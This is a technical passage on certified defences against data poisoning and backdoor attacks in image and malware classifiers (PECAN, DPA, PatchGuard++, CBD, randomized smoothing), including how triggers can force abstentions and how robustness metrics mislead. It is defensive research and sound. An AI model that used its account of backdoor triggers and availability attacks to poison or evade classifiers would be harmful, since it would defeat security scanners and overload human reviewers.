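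$\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The radius is a distance in the test input, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and does not cover poisoned training data.

The formula comes from the most fragile base classifier among those that give the candidate a probability of at least $p$ around the original input. This classifier's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the input a distance $d$ towards that boundary, the candidate's probability can fall to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A bound of $p = 0.9$ therefore gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$, and the radius shrinks to zero as $p$ falls to one half.

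Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, a finite sample cannot rule out a rare different label, so the bound is $p = \alpha^{1/n}$. The table uses $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.464 | Abstain |
| 10 | 0.501 | $0.003\sigma$ |
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | $3.81\sigma$ |

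Nine unanimous votes are too few to certify any radius at this error rate. When there are already many votes, extra samples increase the radius only slowly. Doubling the radius given by 1,000 unanimous votes would take more than 16 million unanimous votes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples, so 16 million would take about five hours at that speed.

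More samples can resolve a statistical abstention only if the candidate's true probability is above one half. At 51%, about 24,000 samples will typically raise the lower bound above one half, and the certified radius is then at most $0.025\sigma$. At 49%, a valid lower bound will almost never exceed one half, however many samples the defender draws.

The 25 votes from before show how the threshold of one half can be stricter than necessary. Suppose 25 noisy copies give 11 votes to the top label and 5 to the next, and the other 9 scatter over further labels. The top label has 44% of the vote, so the certification procedure abstains, and it would probably continue to abstain if the proportions stayed the same in a much larger sample. Yet if 44% and 20% were the exact probabilities, the general form of Cohen and colleagues' theorem would give a radius of

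$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(0.44) - \Phi^{-1}(0.20)\bigr) \approx 0.35\sigma.$$

The procedure misses this radius because it bounds only the candidate's probability and assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival. Bounding every rival separately avoids this, but Levine and Feizi point out that the estimation error then grows with the number of labels. The same assignment makes null votes useless in randomized smoothing, because the procedure would count each one as a vote for the rival. Levine and Feizi can allow null votes because they evaluate every column and therefore know each label's exact count.

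Cohen and colleagues have a second procedure, which takes less computation, for users who want only a label. It tests whether the top label beats the next one by more than chance would explain, and abstains if it does not. With 11 votes against 5, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time, far above the permitted 0.1%, so this procedure abstains too. With 110 against 50, it would return the label, while the certification procedure would still abstain. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, the label-only procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An abstention rate for randomized smoothing is therefore hard to interpret without the procedure, the number of samples and $\alpha$.

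*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses randomized smoothing to hide details of a user's input from anyone who sees the prediction. Its guarantee is a pair $(R, \alpha)$, which includes both the radius and its failure probability. In the paper's experiments, drawing more samples at the same noise level improved both privacy and accuracy but required more computation per query.

Extra computation of this kind cannot certify an uncertified vote in PECAN. The proof method is deterministic, so rerunning it on the same classifier and input fails again. A more precise proof method might certify the vote, but only if no permitted trigger changes it.

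### The right label or an alarm

Some systems may respond to an attack with a warning instead of a label. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) does this for patch attacks, and gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that returns control to the driver when it detects a patch.

PatchGuard++ uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image (33 by 33 pixels in the experiments), so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. The defender slides a mask large enough to cover such a block over the feature map and records the network's prediction at each position. If a masked prediction is confident and differs from the unmasked one, the system raises an alarm. It ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold $\tau$, and Xiang and Mittal say these "abstain".

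The defence certifies an image if every masked prediction on the clean version is confident and correct. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one mask covers all the corrupted features. The features outside that mask are unchanged, so this masked prediction is still confident and correct. If the patch changes the unmasked prediction, the two predictions disagree and the system raises an alarm. If the unmasked prediction stays correct, the system returns it unless another masked prediction disagrees, in which case it raises an alarm.

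The system therefore never returns a wrong label for a certified image, but the attacker may be able to stop it from returning any label. A certified radius rules out both outcomes. How much the difference matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A driver can take over when a car's system raises an alarm, but a spam filter that holds back every suspicious message might let an attacker block ordinary mail.

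A single low-confidence prediction also does more harm here than in the column defence, where a null column only fails to add to the winner's lead. In PatchGuard++, one low-confidence masked prediction on the clean image removes the certificate, because the attacker might put the patch under that mask. Raising $\tau$ makes the system ignore more predictions, which reduces false alarms on clean images but also reduces the number of certificates.

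Xiang and Mittal compare PatchGuard++ with earlier defences, including PatchGuard and BagCert, that guarantee the correct label and cannot raise an alarm instead. The patch covers 2% of the pixels on ImageNet and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Promise under attack | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: certified | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard (BagNet version) | Correct label | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
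| BagCert | Correct label | 46.0% | 22.9% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.8$ | Correct label or alarm | 62.9% | 28.0% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.5$ | Correct label or alarm | 60.9% | 39.0% | 78.0% | 76.3% |

With $\tau = 0.3$, PatchGuard++ reaches 56.1% clean and 45.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy is 19.4 percentage points higher than PatchGuard's at a similar clean accuracy. Some of that gain comes from a weaker guarantee, which allows either a correct label or an alarm, but we can't tell how much from the table alone. A system that raised an alarm for every image would always satisfy this guarantee, so certified accuracy is informative only alongside clean accuracy.

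The difference also matters to anyone who uses such a detector inside a vote. Zhang and colleagues use PatchGuard++ to check the votes of their image classifiers, and PECAN's theorem requires a certified vote to stay the same under every permitted trigger. A guarantee of "this label or an alarm" is too weak for that. Suppose the winner's 11 votes all had only this guarantee and the ensemble treated an alarm as a null vote. A trigger that set off all 11 alarms would leave the winner with no votes, and the runner-up would win with its 5.

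### An alarm about the whole classifier

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a certified backdoor detector that inspects a trained classifier before anyone uses it. The user has a small set of clean examples but no access to the training data. The detector either accepts the classifier or raises an alarm, and does not guarantee the label of any particular input.

The detector takes one example from each class, adds Gaussian noise many times, and records how often the classifier gives each label. It then averages each label's frequency over the examples and uses the largest average as the score. With four classes, a clean classifier should score close to 1/4, because most noisy copies keep the label of their original example. A backdoor with a small and reliable trigger pulls noisy copies from every class towards the attacker's target label, which raises the score. To decide what counts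 as high, the user trains clean "shadow" classifiers on the available examples and compares their scores with the score of the classifier being tested.

The guarantee uses the same normal-curve argument as randomized smoothing. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the examples, and let $\pi$ be the lowest probability, over those examples, that a triggered and then noisy copy gets the target label. Without the trigger, a noisy copy must still get the target label with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Delta/\sigma)$. If this exceeds the alarm threshold $t$, detection is certain, so the condition is

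$$\Delta < \sigma\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\bigr).$$

With $\pi = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, the detector is certain to catch every trigger smaller than $1.64\sigma$. The guarantee covers only triggers that are small and keep working under noise. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect fragile triggers, such as those of the WaNet attack, but argue that simple noise defences can deal with such attacks.

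A detector that always raised an alarm would again have a perfect guarantee, so Xiang and colleagues also bound the rate of false alarms. With many shadow classifiers and a significance level of 5%, the bound approaches 5%. To catch more attacks, they often discard the highest fifth of the shadow scores as outliers, and the bound then approaches 24%. In a test with small random triggers, the detector caught 98% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, all with a guarantee, and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, it caught 72%, only 40% with a guarantee, and flagged 10% of the clean ones.

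Zhang and colleagues note that these detection rates are higher than PECAN's certified accuracy because detection is the easier task. The percentages also count different things, since the detector's certified rate is a share of attacks and certified accuracy is a share of test inputs. A user whose classifier fails the inspection still doesn't have a working one. The detector's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the attacker controls the entire training process, while PECAN's proof requires the defender to do the training.

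## How an attacker can cause abstentions

A spam filter may have been trained on poisoned mail and may be classifying a message that already contains a trigger. A cautious operator might therefore choose a threshold $q$, the largest number of insertions and deletions an attacker is likely to have made, and have the whole system abstain when its certified radius is below $q$. This rule makes it harder to change an answer, but an attacker who can push the radius below $q$ can prevent the filter from answering.

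### A certificate computed from poisoned data

A radius computed from poisoned data is still valid, as Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 of the PECAN paper. Let $\tilde D$ and $\tilde x$ be the training set and input that the operator has, $\bar A$ the PECAN ensemble, and $r$ the radius it computes from them. Unless the result is "no certificate",

$$\forall D, x:\quad \tilde D \in S_r(D)\ \wedge\ \tilde x \in \pi(x)\ \Longrightarrow\ \bar A_{\tilde D}(\tilde x) = \bar A_D(x).$$

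The clean data $D$ and $x$ are unknown, but if the attacker could have turned them into $\tilde D$ and $\tilde x$ within the budget, both pairs give the same label.

The proof relies on symmetry. PECAN's ordinary guarantee holds for any starting point, so it covers every training set within $r$ of $\tilde D$ and every input in $\pi(\tilde x)$. The distance between two training sets is the same in both directions, and if the trigger changed at most $s$ features of $x$, changing the same features of $\tilde x$ restores $x$. The guarantee therefore covers the clean data too.

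This fails if the threat model does not allow the attacker's changes to be reversed. Suppose a spammer can add words to a message but not remove them. The clean message is then the received one with some words removed, so a check that only tries adding words would miss it. The operator would have to check removals instead.

If the attacker made at most $q$ changes and the system answers at threshold $q$, the answer is the same one that clean data would have produced, though it may still be wrong.

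### Silencing a vote takes fewer changes than overturning it

Theorem 4.2 does not say when the system will answer. The PECAN paper gives no condition for this, but one for DPA follows from Levine and Feizi's proof. An attack of size $a$ lowers the winner's margin over any rival by at most $2a$, and the radius is half the smallest margin, rounded down. If $r$ is the radius on clean data and $\tilde r$ the radius on poisoned data, then for $a \le r$

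$$\tilde r \ge r - a.$$

With $a = q$, the system is certain to answer if $r - q \ge q$, which means

$$r \ge 2q.$$

The vote counts alone can't guarantee an answer for any smaller $r$, because $q$ changes might move $q$ votes from the winner to the runner-up and lower the radius by $q$.

This example uses the earlier vote, with 16 votes for label 0, 6 for label 1 and 3 for label 2. Label 0 wins ties, and $q = 3$.

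| Votes moved from 0 to 1 | Label 0 | Label 1 | Computed radius | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6 | 5 | Label 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 3 | Label 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 2 | Abstains |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 0 | Abstains |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 2 | Abstains |
| 9 | 7 | 15 | 3 | Label 1 |

After three changes, label 0 still wins 13 to 9, as the clean radius of 5 guaranteed. But the computed radius has fallen to 2, so the system abstains. A vote of 17 to 5, which has a radius of 6, would not have led to an abstention, since three changes leave it at 14 to 8 with a radius of 3.

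The threshold raises the number of changes an attacker needs to make the system return label 1 from six to nine. In general, if every change moves a vote, an attacker needs $r - q + 1$ changes to make the system abstain instead of answering correctly, and $r + q + 1$ to make it return the runner-up's label. Raising $q$ by one means the attacker needs one more change to cause a false answer and one fewer to cause an abstention.

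Poisoning can also raise a radius. Suppose the clean vote is 13 to 9 for the wrong label, so the system abstains at $q = 3$. Three changes could make it 16 to 6, and the system would return the wrong label with a radius of 5 instead of abstaining. This is consistent with Theorem 4.2, because the wrong label was already winning on clean data.

For DPA, the rule means that the share of test inputs guaranteed a correct answer at threshold $q$, under any attack of size $q$, is at least the published certified accuracy at $2q$. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, half of the test images keep their correct label under nine insertions or deletions. To guarantee that half of the test images also get an answer, the threshold and the attack size can be no larger than four.

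### How a trigger makes votes uncertifiable

In PECAN, an attacker can lower the radius without poisoning anything. If a certified vote for the winner loses its certificate, $N_1$ falls by 1 and $N_3$ rises by 1, so the radius falls by 1, just as if the attacker had moved the vote to the runner-up.

Suppose all 25 votes in the example are certified and a trigger makes three of the winner's votes uncertifiable without changing any label. The visible vote is still 16 to 6, but $N_1 - N_2 - N_3 = 13 - 6 - 3 = 4$, so the radius is 2 and the system abstains at $q = 3$. If the trigger does this to six of the winner's votes, the result is $10 - 6 - 6 = -2$ and there is no certificate.

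A vote that was certified on the clean input can lose its certificate on the triggered input, because the check covers everything within $s$ changed features of the input it receives. The trigger may already have changed up to $s$ features, so the check can reach inputs that differ from the clean one in up to $2s$ features. The attacker could not have produced all of these from the clean input, but the operator does not know which input was clean and has to allow for each possibility. A trigger therefore only has to bring the input close to a decision boundary, without crossing it, to remove the certificate.

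If a vote is constant within $2s$ features of the clean input, it is also constant within $s$ features of every triggered version. The $2q$ rule therefore also holds for PECAN if the check is exact and the operator computes the clean radius with a trigger budget of $2s$. If the check is incomplete, the rule is not guaranteed to hold, because the check may fail to confirm that a vote is constant around the triggered input even when it is.

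### PECAN against two real attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on data sets they had poisoned with two published backdoor attacks. One of these, BadNets, adds small patches to images. They used it on 0.2% of the training images in MNIST and in CIFAR10-02, which has 10,000 training and 2,000 test images from two of CIFAR-10's classes, and left the training labels unchanged. The patches were 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR10-02. On MNIST, they used nine different 4-by-4 patches in various places. The attack was meant to make the model label patched images of other classes as 0. PECAN had 100 base classifiers for CIFAR10-02 and 600 for MNIST, and used PatchGuard++ to check their votes.

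| Data set | Defence | Attack success, triggered | Accuracy, triggered | Abstention, triggered | Accuracy, clean | Abstention, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-02 | None | 95.54% | 4.46% | – | 89.74% | – |
| CIFAR10-02 | PatchGuard++ | 1.64% | 0.30% | 98.07% | 77.18% | 18.33% |
| CIFAR10-02 | DPA | 6.21% | 24.60% | 69.19% | 70.00% | 23.45% |
| CIFAR10-02 | PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 69.60% | 23.95% |
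| MNIST | None | 84.93% | 15.07% | – | 92.61% | – |
| MNIST | PatchGuard++ | 0.76% | 4.77% | 94.47% | 38.71% | 60.84% |
| MNIST | DPA | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% | 20.31% |
| MNIST | PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% | 20.31% |

PECAN and DPA have identical results on MNIST because Zhang and colleagues set PatchGuard++'s confidence threshold to 1, which makes PECAN equivalent to DPA. The good MNIST result therefore comes from partitioning the training data, without any guarantee against triggers. Zhang and colleagues also chose each threshold to maximise the difference between accuracy and attack success, which an operator who has never seen the trigger could not do.

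The other attack is the explanation-guided backdoor attack (XBA), the malware attack from the start of this reference. Zhang and colleagues used it to alter 0.1% of EMBER's training examples, then changed three features of each malware file in the triggered test set. PECAN and DPA each had 3,000 base classifiers. To check votes, PECAN used CROWN-IBP, which computes bounds on a network's outputs over all permitted triggers and trains networks to tighten these bounds. The table also includes CROWN-IBP as a separate defence with a single network.

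| Defence | Attack success, triggered | Accuracy, triggered | Abstention, triggered | Accuracy, clean | Abstention, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 62.04% | 32.27% |
| DPA | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% | 5.20% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% | 56.42% |
| FPA | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 76.41% | 23.38% |

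Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA) gives each base classifier some of the features instead of some of the training examples, so a small fixed trigger reaches only a few classifiers. It did better than PECAN in every column of this table, although its guarantee does not cover inserted, deleted or relabelled training examples and it works less well against varying triggers. Against BadNets it abstained on every image, clean or triggered. It had to divide the pixels among so many classifiers that each saw only 4 pixels on CIFAR10-02 and 14 on MNIST.

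The triggered and clean test sets contain different mixtures of classes, so the difference between their abstention rates isn't the effect of the trigger. In the XBA test, the triggered files are all malware, while the clean test set also includes harmless software. In CIFAR10-02, the triggered images all belong to the class under attack, which makes up half of the clean test set.

For CIFAR10-02, the abstention rate on clean images still gives a bound on the patch's effect. Even if all of PECAN's abstentions on clean images fell on the attacked class, they would cover only 47.90% of it. With the patch, PECAN abstained on 77.27% of that class, so the patch accounts for at least 29 percentage points. For PatchGuard++, the same calculation gives at most 36.66% without the patch, compared with 98.07% with it. On EMBER, the method gives no useful bound for PECAN, because its abstention rate on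 clean files is so high that malware alone could account for most of it.

### What the attack success rate counts

Zhang and colleagues define attack success as the share of test inputs that the system labels correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, with a large enough radius. Their numbers do not fit this definition. In most rows, attack success, accuracy and abstention on triggered inputs add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Under the definition, the total would be lower, because inputs that the system already labels wrongly without the trigger would belong to none of the three. The paper's appendix also reports attack success on clean tests as 1.14% for PECAN and 1.63% for the undefended model, where the definition would give zero. The 1.63% is exactly the undefended model's error rate on clean files. The attack success figures therefore appear to count every wrong answer, whether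 or not the trigger caused it.

PECAN's row for CIFAR10-02 adds up to 101%, so at least one of its three figures is probably a misprint.

The XBA attack altered 600 training examples, which is a distance of 1,200, and PECAN counted an answer only if its radius was at least 1,200. By Theorem 4.2, PECAN would have given each of these answers with clean training data and the clean file. PECAN's 2.19% therefore consists of malware that it would have missed without any attack, so the attack's success against PECAN is zero under the stated definition.

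By the same reasoning, DPA's certificate rules out poisoning as the cause of the wrong answers in its 33.91%, so the ensemble would have given them for the same triggered files even with clean training data. Some are probably ordinary errors, since DPA also returned wrong answers for 15.74% of the clean test set. The trigger alone must have caused the others. XBA chooses features that models treat as strong evidence of harmless software, so changing them could plausibly cause errors even in models trained on clean data.

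### Why PECAN left most of the malware unanswered

PECAN needed a radius of 1,200 from an ensemble whose largest possible radius is 1,500. Suppose all 3,000 base classifiers agree on the label but $u$ of the votes are uncertified. The margin is then $(3{,}000 - u) - u$, and it must be at least 2,400, so $u$ can be at most 300. If more than 10% of the votes are uncertified, the system abstains even though all the classifiers agree. Each certified vote for the other label also lowers this limit. DPA needs the same margin but has no uncertified votes to subtract, so it answers whenever at least about 2,700 of its classifiers agree, which is why it abstained much less often than PECAN.

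PECAN abstained on more files when the trigger was larger. The appendix gives results for three versions of the attack, and in each one PECAN's certificate had to cover as many features as the attacker changed.

| Features changed | Undefended model, wrong answers | PECAN, wrong answers | PECAN, correct answers | PECAN, abstentions | PECAN, abstentions on clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.75% | 3.82% | 49.44% | 46.74% | 22.51% |
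| 2 | 44.26% | 3.38% | 35.27% | 61.34% | 29.45% |
| 3 | 67.16% | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 56.42% |

As triggers get larger, PECAN gives fewer wrong answers, mainly because it abstains more often. Its share of correct answers also falls.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to exactly the size of their own attack. An operator would have to guess the size, and would have little room to be cautious, because the maximum radius of 1,500 covers at most 750 altered examples, or 0.125% of the training set. Under the tested attack, no file is guaranteed an answer, because the $2q$ rule would require a clean radius of 2,400, far more than 3,000 classifiers can give even when they all agree and every vote is certified.

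### When a person or another model has to answer

Zhang and colleagues recognise that attackers might deliberately cause abstentions, and suggest that a fallback mechanism or a person handle them. The choice of fallback largely determines how much protection PECAN gives in practice. The next table shows the results for the three-feature trigger under three fallbacks.

| What the scanner does with unanswered files | Triggered malware that gets through | Cost on the clean test set |
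|---|---|---|
| Lets them through | 70.54% | Any malware among the unanswered files gets through |
| Uses the ensemble's label without a certificate | 25.47% | 10.85% of all files get a wrong label |
| Holds them for a person | 2.19%, plus any that the person misses | 56.42% of all files need a review |

If the scanner lets unanswered files through, it misses more malware than the undefended model, which missed 67.16%. Using the uncertified label for those files instead lowers the miss rate to 25.47%. Zhang and colleagues report this version as an empirical defence without guarantees, and say it outperforms Isolation Forest, the best of the other empirical defences they tested, which removes unusual training examples and missed 28.74%. The difference is too small to establish this, because the Isolation Forest figure has a standard error of 8.71 points. Isolation Forest was also more accurate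 on clean files, at 94.16% against 89.15%, although it discarded 73,961 training examples to remove 146 of the 600 poisoned ones.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide fallbacks into two groups. Some always produce an answer but a less reliable one, such as a simpler and more robust model, hand-written rules or a constant default. If the system abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, its average usefulness is

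$$u = (1 - a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Other fallbacks preserve reliability at the expense of time, money or service. A login system can refuse access, a car can stop, a more precise certifier can try again, or a person can decide. The average cost is then

$$c = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model to make a decision. If the model takes 5 milliseconds and a person takes 5 seconds, the average decision time is 55 milliseconds when the system abstains on 1% of inputs and about 4.5 seconds when it abstains on 90%.

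One example is an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends uncertified ones to human reviewers. An attacker who gets a trigger into a widely used code library could send every app that uses it to review. The reviewers would soon have more work than they could handle, which would delay harmless updates too.

Lorenz and colleagues tested whether such attacks are realistic by poisoning single networks so that a trigger would make their predictions hard to certify. With an extra 1% of poisoned images in MNIST's training set, a normally trained network's predictions could still be certified on 86.6% of ordinary test images, compared with 87.5% before. On images with the trigger, the certified share fell from 88.3% to 15.6%, and in another experiment with the same settings it fell to 3.5%. An attacker who controlled the training could lower it by up to 95 percentage points. On German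 traffic signs, poisoning reduced the certified share from 83.0% to 40.8% for networks trained specifically for certification.

Networks trained to withstand the largest pixel changes on MNIST were an exception and still certified 93.6% of the triggered images. But they labelled only 8.8% of triggered images correctly on average, so most of these certificates must have been for wrong answers.

Existing backdoor defences helped little. Removing neurons that were inactive on clean images raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to at most 38.0%. Two detection methods missed the attack because they rely on signs of a particular target label, and this attack has no target label.

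An operator who tests only on clean data will therefore underestimate how often the system may need its fallback. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. They also hope for certificates that cover attacks on training as well as on inputs. PECAN provides one, and *FullCert* (2024) also certifies a neural network's training and inference together. Such a certificate protects the label but still lets an attacker cause abstentions, so Lorenz and colleagues separately ask for guarantees on how often an attacker can do this.

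For DPA, the $2q$ rule provides such a guarantee one input at a time, but it requires a large clean radius. Adding 1% to MNIST's training set means inserting 600 images. At that threshold, a test image needs a clean radius of 1,200 to be guaranteed an answer, while the median certified size with 3,000 partitions was 509.

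## Summarising the radii of a whole test set

A defence computes a radius for each test input, so comparing two defences means condensing thousands of radii into a few numbers. The choice of summary can change which defence ranks higher.

Suppose defences A and B both classify the same ten test inputs correctly. A gives a radius of 10 on four of them and no certificate on the other six, while B gives a radius of 3 on all ten. The average radius over certified inputs only is 10 for A and 3 for B. If a missing certificate counts as 0, A's average falls to 4, which is still higher than B's. But against an attack of size 3, B guarantees all ten answers and A guarantees only four. At size 4, A still guarantees four and B guarantees none.

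### Certified accuracy and clean accuracy

Let $m$ be the number of test inputs. For input $i$, let $y_i$ be the correct label, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $r_i$ the radius, which is $\diamond$ if there is no certificate. The comparison $\diamond \ge R$ is false for every $R$, including 0. Certified accuracy at $R$ and clean accuracy are then

$$\mathrm{CA}(R) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i \wedge r_i \ge R], \qquad \mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i].$$

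The certified-accuracy curve plots $\mathrm{CA}(R)$ against $R$. It never rises, because a certificate for one attack size also covers every smaller size. In DPA every prediction has a radius of at least 0, so the curve starts at clean accuracy. In PECAN it can start lower, since a correct prediction may have no certificate. A and B both have a clean accuracy of 100%, but A's curve starts at 40%.

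In a results table, "accuracy" may mean certified accuracy or clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 42.44% for PECAN on clean EMBER files, which is certified accuracy at their chosen attack size. The same ensemble's clean accuracy is 89.15%.

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines certified accuracy as the lowest accuracy on the whole test set that any permitted poisoning could cause. Counting individual certificates gives only a lower bound on this. In the paper's example, an attacker who poisons three training examples can cause either of two test inputs to be misclassified, but not both at once. Counting individual certificates therefore gives a certified accuracy of 0, although the worst-case accuracy is one half.

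For a classifier in which every training example within a fixed distance of the test input votes, certifying a group of test inputs together gives a better bound. If the inputs in the group have different predicted labels, removing one training example takes a supporting vote from at most one of them, so the attacker has to divide the removals among them. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, this bound raised certified accuracy by 15.1%. Two papers could therefore report different certified accuracies for the same model if only one of them used it.

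### The median and the average

The median radius is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least one half:

$$r_{\mathrm{med}} = \max\{R : \mathrm{CA}(R) \ge 1/2\}.$$

Defence B has a median certified radius of 3, while Defence A has no median because fewer than half of its predictions have a certificate. A median also needs to be reported with the settings that produced it. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) attributes DPA's median of 9 on CIFAR-10 to 250 partitions, but Levine and Feizi report a median of 9 for 50 partitions and 5 for 250.

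The average certified radius usually counts wrong predictions and missing certificates as 0:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i], \qquad \text{with } \diamond \text{ counted as } 0.$$

The average certified radius equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve. For whole-number radii, that is the sum of $\mathrm{CA}(R)$ over $R = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Defence A has 40% certified accuracy at each radius from 1 to 10, which adds up to 4, and defence B has 100% at each radius from 1 to 3, which adds up to 3.

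Some papers average over certified inputs only, which can favour a defence that certifies fewer inputs. If A lost the certificates on three of its four certified inputs, this average would still be 10.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) has a real example of the same problem, in a task where the answer is an angle and an error of up to 10° counts as correct. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, three methods have certified accuracies of 95%, 39% and 2%, but all three are close to 100% accurate on certified inputs alone. (The paper abbreviates certified accuracy as "ACR", which elsewhere means average certified radius.) An average over a subset is informative if the size of the subset is reported with it. *RRISE* (2026), for instance, gives the average radius of borderline inputs together with the share of test inputs that are borderline.

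| Measure | Wrong prediction | Correct, radius 0 | Correct, no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Failure | Success | Success |
| Certified accuracy at 0 | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Certified accuracy at $R > 0$ | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Median radius | Below every radius | 0 | Below every radius |
| Average certified radius | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over certified inputs | Varies between papers | 0 | Left out |
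| Abstention rate at a threshold above 0 | Depends only on the radius | Abstention | Abstention |

### Two kinds of abstention in one rate

For a threshold of $q$ insertions and deletions, the abstention rate is

$$\mathrm{Abst}(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[r_i = \diamond \ \vee\ r_i < q].$$

Zhang and colleagues write the condition as $r_i/|D| < 2R\%$, for an attacker who alters $R$% of the training set, but do not explain how the inequality applies to a diamond. In their results on clean EMBER files, PECAN's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so the abstentions must include every file without a certificate.

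Merging the two cases hides a difference that matters to an operator. Suppose a third defence, C, gives a radius of 10 on four of the ten inputs and 3 on the other six. At a threshold of 4, A and C both abstain on six inputs. If the operator lowers the threshold to 3, C answers all ten, while A still answers four. A trigger alone might change the answer on A's six inputs, but not on C's.

In the EMBER test the threshold was 1,200, so a file with a radius of 1,199 and a file with no certificate both count as abstentions. We therefore can't tell how many answers a lower threshold would recover from PECAN's abstention rate of 56.42% on clean files alone. The two cases also have different remedies. PECAN gives no certificate only when some votes are uncertified, so a more precise check of the votes might help. A radius below the threshold may just mean the ensemble is too small, as with the 400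 classifiers that could not reach a radius of 240 even when unanimous.

Reporting the share of inputs with no certificate separately would solve this. It adds only one number, because this share is the same at every threshold. At a threshold of 4, A's rate of 60% consists entirely of inputs without a certificate, while C's rate of 60% consists entirely of inputs with a short radius.

### The objection to average certified radius

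*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using the average radius for randomized smoothing, where the radius depends on how often noisy copies of an input get the same label. The paper reviews 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

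Their theorem concerns a classifier that gives every input the same label. Noise never changes its answer, so with $N$ noisy copies and error probability $\alpha$ its radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$ everywhere. If it always returns the most common of $K$ labels, it is right on at least $1/K$ of the test inputs, and

$$\mathrm{ACR} \ge \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N}).$$

This grows without limit as $N$ increases. To exceed an average of $M$, it is enough to take $N > \ln\alpha / \ln\Phi(MK/\sigma)$. (The published proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem is still true.)

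But with ten equally common classes, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the constant classifier would need about $10^{24}$ noisy copies per image to reach an average radius of 1. With the usual 100,000 copies, its average is only 0.38, and every CIFAR-10 model that Sun and colleagues tested at that noise level had a higher one. Adding more noise inflates the average without requiring more copies. At $\sigma = 2.5$ the constant classifier would reach 0.95, above the highest average in their CIFAR-10 results, 0.844. Comparing models at the same noise level prevents this inflation.

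DPA has the same weakness. If all $k$ base classifiers always vote for label 0, the radius is $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$ on every input, and the average grows in proportion to $k$. With ten equally common classes and 3,000 partitions, this useless ensemble has an average certified radius of 150.

A constant classifier can also score well on certified accuracy when the classes are unbalanced. If 90% of the test traffic is harmless, a detector that labels everything harmless has a certified accuracy of 90% at every radius the sampling can certify. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) prefers certified accuracy because errors and abstentions both lower it, so a detector that always predicts the majority class gets no credit for the inputs it misclassifies. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class would reveal such a detector.

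Sun and colleagues also show that the ranking can depend on the number of noisy copies. Their example uses $\sigma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and two equally common classes. One classifier is constant, and the other labels 90% of each input's noisy copies correctly.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
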